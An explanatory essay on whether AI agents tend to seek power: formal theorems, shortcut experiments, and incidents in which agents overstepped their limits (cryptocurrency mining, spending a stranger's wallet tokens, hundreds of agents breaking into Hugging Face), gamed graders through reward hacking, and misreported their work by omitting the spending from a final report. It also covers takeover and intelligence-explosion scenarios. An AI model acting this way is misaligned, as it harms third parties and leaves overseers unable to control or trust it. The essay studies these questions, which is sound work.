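POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward at s itself, which it can no longer affect. The average runs over a range of possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the number finite when γ is close to 1. So power here means the ability to achieve many different goals. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because that is the average of one random draw. Either place in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger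 of two draws.

Turner and colleagues work out what "most" objectives favour by taking any reward function and reassigning its rewards to the states in every possible order. For example, suppose an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, and it can remain forever in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 orders, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, the agent does better by staying switched on. With a thousand such states, shutdown would be best in one of every thousand orders.

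The theorems extend this to larger environments. If the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, and the agent can't reach the same states by some other route, then at least as many reorderings favour the first action as the second. For agents that maximise average reward, most reorderings favour ending up in the larger set of possible final states. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. They keep the rules but replace the score with other reward functions. Under most of these, it is still best to avoid the ghosts, because a dead player has only one possible future.

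The proofs apply to optimal policies in finite environments and require the relabelled copy to match exactly. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to generalise, but they note that most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture but do not prove that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking power in their sense takes power from others.

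We also can't infer how an agent will behave from what "most" reorderings of its rewards would favour. An order for 1,000 paperclips is one objective, and the agent that stops after six units stops there however many reorderings would favour carrying on. Thorstad makes this criticism using himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of reorderings that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

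Thorstad also considers replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reorderings favour going there, which would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

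A defender of the theorems can accept that second possibility and reply that states should count separately only if the agent's goal could distinguish between them. Money or energy can change almost anything a goal might be about, while counting a different sheep changes next to nothing. I think this is the natural reply, but it relies on an assumption about real goals that the theorems don't supply. Turner and colleagues also accept part of the criticism. They write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage the harmful kinds of power-seeking.

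### Goals picked at random

Gallow uses decision theory to address the question. He supposes that nobody knows what a superintelligent agent wants, and treats its desires as a random sample from all possible desires. The sampling favors no possible world over another, and how much the agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes any other. Under these assumptions, he proves that in a one-off decision between any two actions, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one.

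Small biases appear when there are three or more options. An action with one certain result can be very good or very bad for a random goal, while the value of an action with many possible results averages out to something middling. The certain action is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances of choosing the three options are 38, 33 and 29 percent. He sees no reason to think that the results of gathering resources are generally more certain, and he suspects that the results of improving one's own intelligence are less certain.

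Gallow finds a stronger bias towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered ten different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent will probably wait. But this is not a bias towards staying alive. Gallow describes a game in which the agent can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and gets to choose again only if it plays and survives. Most random goals favour pulling the trigger, because that is the only way to get more choices.

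The third bias he describes is towards keeping one's present desires, since an agent with different desires would often make choices that its present self would regret. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this. They argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow's results are much weaker than Turner's largely because he lets an agent care about how it reaches an outcome. An AI that loves calculating digits of pi might dislike interrupting its work to take over a data centre, even if it would calculate faster afterwards. For such an agent, taking a resource and then following the old plan is not equivalent to just following the old plan, so the conditions for V(B) ≥ V(A) fail.

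The weak point is the assumption that the value an agent places on one world is independent of the value it places on another. Someone who would be pleased with 1,000 paperclips would probably be pleased with 1,001. If an agent cares a great deal about the result and hardly at all about how it gets there, the inequality nearly holds again. When online critics objected to his assumptions, Gallow replied that he had used the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked which one they would use instead. The question is fair, because calling power-seeking "likely" requires some view of which goals are likely.

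Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes fewer assumptions. His agent maximises expected utility over a series of choices that lead to one of at least three final outcomes. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no set of values is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent between all the outcomes. He does not assume that the agent's values for different outcomes are independent. He defines an agent's power as the range of probabilities over outcomes that it can bring about.

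Tarsney proves that a random agent choosing between two positions is more likely than not to choose the one that allows everything the other does and something more. If that position extends the range of possibilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even take some risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power extend an agent's range in roughly this way, though he admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization".

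Few real choices are so one-sided, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them and still predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that likes every outcome but one is certain to get an outcome it likes in the first position and has an 11/12 chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/9 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/4 chance in the second. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes.

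That difficulty mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome, because nearly every goal is easier to achieve with that power. Tarsney notes two exceptions: the agent may already have excellent prospects, as the pass-or-fail paperclip agent does, or the drawbacks of seeking power may outweigh the benefits. We can predict little from his results in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest can't get close to total control. His results are therefore more useful for understanding a system that is close to controlling everything than one that has little power and is deciding whether to steal a password.

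One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney also points out that a bias toward seeking power need not be large to be worrying. A 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would already be a serious danger. This is true, but the 50 percent would have to apply to agents that people actually build, and Tarsney doesn't claim that their goals will be anything like random.

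### From ideal agents to trained ones

*AI prediction case study 5* divides Omohundro's argument into two claims. The weaker is that an ordinary AI design could end up with the drives he describes, and the stronger is that it very likely would. The case study finds strong evidence in his paper for the weaker claim. The theorems add to that evidence, but they describe agents that already have a fixed objective and pursue it perfectly. Training, by contrast, adjusts a system until its behaviour scores well, and developers have no written record of whatever objective results.

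Later work tries to close this gap. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) summarises two related results. Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the tendency also appears in a broad class of decision-makers, optimal or not, whose objectives can be changed by adjusting a parameter. Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent which learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is mathematical, not experimental, and it assumes that training gives the agent such a goal.

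Clark tries to make the argument without assuming random goals. As long as people can cancel a task, an agent that is sure of its goal might lose what it is working towards, so it has a reason to make cancellation less likely. This argument doesn't establish how strong that reason is, and Clark concedes that it gives "an incentive, not a prediction". The paperclip order shows how small the incentive can be. If the only danger to the clips is a 1 percent chance that the operator cancels, disabling the off switch is worth trying only if the attempt fails less than 1 percent of the time. Clark also exempts agents that are uncertain about their own goals, because a human veto can give them useful information.

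Training could also make an AI want resources even when they wouldn't help with its task. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where they were abundant, learned to chop as fast as possible and then stripped new environments bare. Both agents came to treat something that had accompanied success in training as a goal in itself, without needing to work out that resources are useful for almost any goal.

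Thorstad doubts that this would scale up to a catastrophe, since the clearest cases come from very simple systems. Language models, by contrast, learn from text on nearly every subject and can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer is evidence that the model understands what people would want, but weaker evidence of what a model would do with real tools, a difficult task and little supervision, because a system can describe a rule correctly and still break it.

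Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extra resources may become useful to a system, depending on its objective and constraints. To apply this to a trained agent, researchers would need to find out whether it stops when the task is done, what it does when the permitted route fails, and whether the risk of getting caught changes its behaviour.

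## Have AI systems taken resources they were not given?

In a small share of controlled tests, researchers have seen AI agents take resources they were not given. Alibaba and OpenAI have also described incidents in which their own agents used computing power, money or passwords that nobody had given them. So a system can take more than its operators granted it, as the chain of six claims requires. It is less clear how often this happens, what causes it, and whether these agents were behaving as Bostrom and Omohundro predicted or just cheating on a test.

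### Forbidden shortcuts in office work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten language models seven routine computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent has to keep a team's services running as the team's cloud budget runs out. The official procedure is to scale the services down, ask for an extension and record the decision. The shortcut is to move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit work to a group of processors before a deadline. It can request a larger quota for its own account, or use a more privileged account that nobody assigned to it. A third job is an audit that will pass if the agent makes a transfer into a restricted reserve. In the other four, the shortcut is to override maintenance controls, tamper with a planned shutdown or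 leave hidden notes for later sessions.

Each model did every job three times under each of eight conditions, which makes 168 runs per model and 1,680 in all. In the baseline, the rules forbid the shortcut and the official procedure works. Four other conditions add an observer, make the rules vague, call success critical, or both call success critical and use existential language. Two conditions permit the shortcut, though in one of them it no longer helps. In the last condition the official procedure cannot succeed, so the agent must either break the rules or fail. A program judged the runs by the state of the files, accounts and controls, so a model could not improve its result by explaining itself well.

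The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two of Google's Gemini models took it in 17 percent of their runs (57 cases), while the other eight models took it in about 2 percent of theirs. Three of the seven jobs accounted for 73 of the 86 cases.

Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, or 33 more cases in 210 runs. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. This fits the calculation for the 1,000-paperclip order, in which an agent has more reason to take a second machine when it is less likely to succeed with its own.

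Even so, the totals imply that the agents avoided the shortcut in at least 70 percent of the blocked runs. An agent that cared only about finishing the task would have taken it nearly every time. Most of these models evidently gave the rules some weight, even when obeying them meant failing the task.

The 5.1 percent figure includes the two conditions that permitted the shortcut, so it is not a rate of disobedience. It also depends on the mix of conditions, and would probably have been higher in a test with more blocked procedures. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues kept the jobs ordinary and the stakes low to make the models less likely to suspect a test or play a part. They note that some earlier experiments found high rates of sabotage when a model faced shutdown, but that later analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. They also warn that their labels describe what an agent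 did, not why.

### Does training make it more common?

Reinforcement learning is a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. If gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any objective, a model might be expected to become more inclined to do both during this stage of training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for such a change in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies saved at many points during training.

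They gave 16 of these copies the same 76 written scenarios, which cover evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deceiving people. They used a second model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each answer contained the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

| Stage of training | Scenarios with such reasoning, out of 76 | Share |
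|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons of better and worse answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

More than half of the rise in the rate happened before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning raised it further at first, but by the end the rate was less than half of what it had been after the first stage. Preliminary results for a larger version of the model also show a fall, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training does not reward power in general. A program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests, so the model may concentrate on the reasoning that solves such problems.

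The early peak is less certain than the rest of the result. A second judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with the first on only 55 percent of the answers at step 200, barely more than chance would produce, compared with 88 percent for the final model. The limit on answer length could also have affected the decline. Each answer had to fit into 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, so a model that had learned to reason at greater length might have run out of room before reaching a plan.

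The model also has nothing to take in these scenarios, so they test only what it writes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports the opposite trend in training that gave agents tools and computers. During one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and inspected network settings unrelated to their tasks. They also communicated more often with agents they were not meant to contact. OpenAI found that training had then reinforced the cheating.

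The two findings are compatible if the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what training rewards. A model that only answers mathematics questions gets no reward for breaking into anything. An agent on a computer might find the answer key, and if using it raises the score, training will make the agent more likely to look for one next time. The comparison is loose because one study scored written answers and the other monitored actions, but it is a reason not to treat reinforcement learning as a single cause.

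### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

A team affiliated with Alibaba built ROME, an open-source agent that writes and runs software. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of security violations from the servers on which ROME was being trained. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing large numbers of calculations.

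The developers first suspected a misconfigured system or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular times over several runs, and when the team checked its own records, it found that the alerts matched episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. The agent had been using some of the graphics processors provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency. This took computing power away from the training and raised its cost. The team's account gives no figure for the computing power used or the currency mined.

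It is not clear why ROME was mining. It had not been prompted to, and its tasks did not require it. The developers call such behaviours "instrumental side effects", but they do not identify a goal that the money would have served. Nothing in their account suggests that ROME had a use for money, whereas Omohundro's chess robot did.

The records are good evidence that ROME's own commands started the mining, but they don't establish that it planned to enrich itself. A model trained on a vast amount of code has probably seen many mining programs, and it could have reproduced one while trying out actions during training. If so, ROME took a resource without wanting it for anything. The episode would still have cost its developers money, but it would be weak evidence for the theory that agents acquire resources because they are useful for reaching goals.

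Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the researchers responded by putting tighter restrictions on the model and improving its training. For the training, they built tasks with hidden security traps, such as a coding job that gives the agent a reason to alter protected system files, and paired them with examples of an agent doing the work safely.

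### Tokens from someone else's wallet

In the second incident, the agent had an obvious use for what it took. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how, on 26 June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Developers pay fees on Sepolia in tokens with little or no real value. OpenAI did not give the model a wallet with tokens in it or permission to spend any.

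The model first tried to get free test tokens from services for developers. When that failed, it wrote a program to check 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were public. One wallet held enough tokens to cover the fees. The model considered whether it was allowed to use the wallet and decided that spending the tokens was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then finished the job and left the spending out of its final report.

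Nobody stopped it, and OpenAI did not find out until 25 September, three months later, during an audit of earlier runs. The company has since added protections to keep models off the internet during similar tests, and its monitoring now alerts security staff immediately if a model connects without permission.

The loss was trivial, and Grigera Naón reports no attempt to collect more than the task needed. The model behaved like the paperclip agent that takes a second machine to fill its order, rather than the one that seizes a factory. OpenAI was more concerned about the model's reasoning, because it had substituted its own estimate of the harm for the owner's permission. That estimate happened to be about right, but a model could reason the same way about a wallet full of real money and be wrong.

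The model also left the spending out of its final report. This matters, although it does not prove that the model meant to deceive anyone. The model had recognised that it might not have permission, so a reader of the report would have wanted to know. If operators learn about such spending only by chance, the risk of getting caught is not much of a deterrent.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and gave some of them enough computing power to run for days. It intended them to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 came to share a message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models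 and datasets.

These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote down before acting. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

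Many of the agents had a task that nobody could complete as instructed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. But some had read the published ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would also check how they got the flag. They set out to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it.

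The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of other attempts at the test. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the others. Over the next two days the agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers. They obtained credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's messaging platform, along with a limited amount of private data. They also took over computing space that a customer was renting from another company, and used it as a base for the attack.

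None of this improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting what they already had. Bostrom's paperclip machine also keeps going because it doubts that it has succeeded, but its doubt is tiny, while these agents had a strong and specific belief that their answers would fail. Simply stating the marking rules might have removed that belief.

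### Working for the group

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
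| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their analysis, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They also found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Small differences between the figures are therefore unreliable. The agents' interest in the grader is better supported, because they discussed it constantly on the board.

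The agents' pursuit of general access is the behavior that most resembles instrumental convergence. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access, information and credentials that might help the group. One wrote that its task had been a hacking challenge but that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Some agents looked for weaknesses, some looked for credentials, and some coordinated the others. Wijk and colleagues found that many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped it would turn up something useful.

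Some agents also gave up their own chances to help the group. To learn how the grader worked, the group needed some agents either to submit their answers early or to risk crashing the program they were working on. Other agents recruited volunteers, usually from those with little computing budget left, and pressed any that hesitated. One agent that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run because it reasoned that its own prospects were already "near zero".

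This is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's prediction that agents will try to stay in existence. But many of the volunteers believed the grader had already disqualified them, which would have left them little to protect. They had also often seen other agents asking for help, and OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in teams. The company thinks the unauthorised communication began as a spillover from that training. If so, an agent that shared a password may have been helping out of habit, without calculating that a stronger group would serve its goal.

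A few agents refused. One saw that others were breaking into Hugging Face's machines, called it unethical and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a private dataset's owner from an account the group had broken into, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. OpenAI also describes agents that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

Wijk and colleagues found that such scruples rarely made much difference. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined it. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task but carried on anyway. One said it did so because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

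The attack slowed when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process shut them down, since the agents had not expected to run out of budget. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. This continued until a security alert on 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the test runs. OpenAI later quarantined the internal model and delayed its largest training runs.

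By then, at least one important agent, which had been directing the work of hundreds of others, no longer seemed to treat the attack as a priority. It had sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's network and the machines that supplied the test programs, and its priorities seemed to change when they found none. This is what we would expect if access to the network was an instrumental goal, pursued only while it looked useful.

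### Convergence, cheating or missing safeguards

Much of the public argument was about whether these agents had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that they had not, because the system "was asked to do something, and it did it". He added that it had basically cheated. Fortune (2026) likewise pointed out that the models were not pursuing a goal they had chosen, since OpenAI had set them a test of how well they could hack.

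Woodward is right that no published evidence points to a rebellion or secret ambition. But OpenAI had told the agents which flaw to use, and many of them recognised that attacking another company went beyond their instructions. The paperclip story doesn't require a rebellion either, and an agent that breaks into a company to pass a test is a small example of the same kind of failure.

OpenAI attributes the behavior mainly to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. The evidence for this is good. The models had never solved nearly all the tasks discussed on the board, the agents constantly discussed the grader, and their training had already rewarded more complicated forms of cheating. *Instrumental Choices* also supports this explanation, because blocking the honest route had the largest effect there too. In the wallet incident the task was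 possible, but the model looked for someone else's tokens only after the permitted ways of getting them had failed.

Reward hacking explains the agents' goal better than it explains what they collected, since an agent cheating to get one answer doesn't need a company's database passwords. Instrumental convergence offers a reason for collecting them, because access can help with whatever obstacle comes next. The two explanations are compatible, with the score as the goal and access as a means to it. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, combined them when discussing a different internal model at OpenAI. He described its behaviour as an early form of instrumental convergence, used to complete an assigned task in ways the user plainly would not want.

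The attack is still a poor test of Bostrom's thesis, which is about agents with very different final goals. These agents nearly all had the same goal, came from two models and could copy one another. Unrelated tasks would provide better evidence. The wallet incident provides some, and Grigera Naón also mentions a September report in which Transluce, a nonprofit, found that OpenAI agents had tried to hack public databases and an Australian government website while doing basic research. But these cases involve only OpenAI's models, so they could reflect something particular about how the company trains them.

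OpenAI is now training models by rewarding them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which may help to show why agents take resources they weren't given. If the main cause is reward hacking on impossible tasks, agents trained this way should largely stop doing it. If they still gather spare credentials during tasks they can complete honestly, instrumental convergence will look like the better explanation.

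Others put more weight on the test conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several mitigating factors: a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, OpenAI had turned off some of the usual guardrails, and some experts thought OpenAI might have set up the test environment badly. OpenAI has since measured the effect of guardrails with an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the software and standing instructions used for ChatGPT.

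This is strong evidence that the behaviour depends on the setting. The production setup made the agent less likely to try to escape, as well as making escape harder. We can therefore infer little from the July rate about how often ordinary users' agents behave this way. ROME was in training when it mined cryptocurrency, and the model that used the wallet was an internal one, so none of the three incidents happened in a product that customers were using.

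A hundredfold reduction can still leave many break-ins when a company runs a great many agents. If one agent in 50 would break into something without the safeguards, and one in 5,000 with them, a million agents given similar tasks would still produce 200 break-ins. The number of agents willing to join an attack may also matter more than the number willing to start one. One agent set up the main message board by asking for help with an impossible task, and most of the 700 that later attacked Hugging Face joined after others had begun.

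## What would let an AI outgrow those who could stop it?

Within days, Hugging Face shut out the agents that attacked it. Operators can shut down an overreaching agent while it is still weak, so anyone who argues that an AI could take control of the planet has to explain why people couldn't do the same to a more ambitious system.

Bostrom argues that one AI system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. The system would have to be able to overcome companies, governments and other AIs even if they joined forces. A system without such an advantage might still survive, for example by hiding copies of itself on rented machines, but it would have to keep hiding.

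In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans models how a weak AI could become dominant. Every person and every AI in the model has some level of strength, the strong can take whatever the weak own, and becoming stronger uses up resources. An AI that starts with no strength must get its first resources without spending any. After that, what it has taken from everyone weaker must be enough for the next increase in strength. If poorly guarded servers provide fewer resources than the AI needs to withstand a police raid, it gets no further than the servers. A takeover therefore requires either that the resources available at each level of strength are enough to reach the next, or that the AI can become much stronger before anyone confronts it.

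### When AI improves AI

One such way is the intelligence explosion that Bostrom imagined for his seed AI. The mathematician I. J. Good had described it in 1966, in a passage Gans quotes. Good reasoned that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* asks whether doubling research effort on AI algorithms, with the same number of chips, would at least double the algorithms' quality. The answer largely determines whether the process speeds up or fizzles out.

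A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and that doubling the quality of their software doubles the amount of research they do each month. Let r be the number of times quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AIs now work twice as fast. So each doubling takes

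2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If r is 1, the extra difficulty and the extra speed cancel out, and quality doubles at a steady pace. The table supposes that the first doubling takes a year. Its last column compares the leader, after ten doublings, with a rival that follows the same path six months later.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Leader's software quality, compared with the rival's |
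|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years | Almost equal |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 years | 1.07 times |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | 1.4 times |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | 32 times |

If r is 2, a rival six months behind the leader eventually has software only 1/32 as good, but if r is 0.8, the same delay hardly matters. So r affects both whether anyone could get a decisive lead and how soon very capable AI arrives.

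In real research, companies keep buying chips, people still do some of the work, and r will probably fall as the easier ideas run out. According to 80,000 Hours, estimates from past research suggest a good chance that r is above 1, though it could be below. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, tried to account for both the feedback and the limits on it. In March 2025 he estimated that the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one year, and that ten years' worth was also possible.

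The number of AIs that a given set of chips can run has recently more than tripled each year because algorithms have improved. If three years of this progress happened in one, 10 million digital workers would become about 270 million, and each would be more capable. Experiments and training runs take time, so this growth would be very fast but slower than the overnight jump that early writers discussed.

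Informed people disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen soon. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that one will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50 percent.

### The evidence from Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

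The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

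METR also guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this guess properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

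To double overall progress, AI would have to speed up the researchers themselves by much more than two times. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that models improve through both more computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must therefore be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up discovery two to three times with the same chips takes four to nine times as much labour. Because each new idea is harder to find than the last, Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, close to the figure of 12 that Anthropic's staff give informally.

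Cotra argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In her calculation, though, ten times the labour yields only twice the progress. We also can't tell from a single doubling whether r is above 1, because research speeds up at first when AIs take over work that people used to do, whether r is high or low. Only later doublings can show whether the acceleration is sustaining itself.

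*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, questions whether AI caused the change. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to improve at working through problems. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and its pace has been roughly steady since. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

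Some of Anthropic's evidence fits this. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the identifiable gains behind its Claude Mythos Preview model to human research, according to a statement quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks AI is responsible for most of the current pace. Progress should continue at the new speed if nostalgebraist is right, or keep getting faster if Cotra is right.

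Another limit is that METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, while research also requires deciding which questions are worth asking. In a separate METR test, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. If AIs stay weak at this kind of judgement, people will remain a bottleneck however fast the coding gets. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

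### Two other laboratories

OpenAI's data come from pretraining, an earlier stage of development in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

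This is a large change, but loss does not directly measure what a finished agent can do, because it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The cause is also disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. That backlog would produce a burst of progress without AI doing the research, and the burst would end once OpenAI had worked through the backlog.

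Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment.

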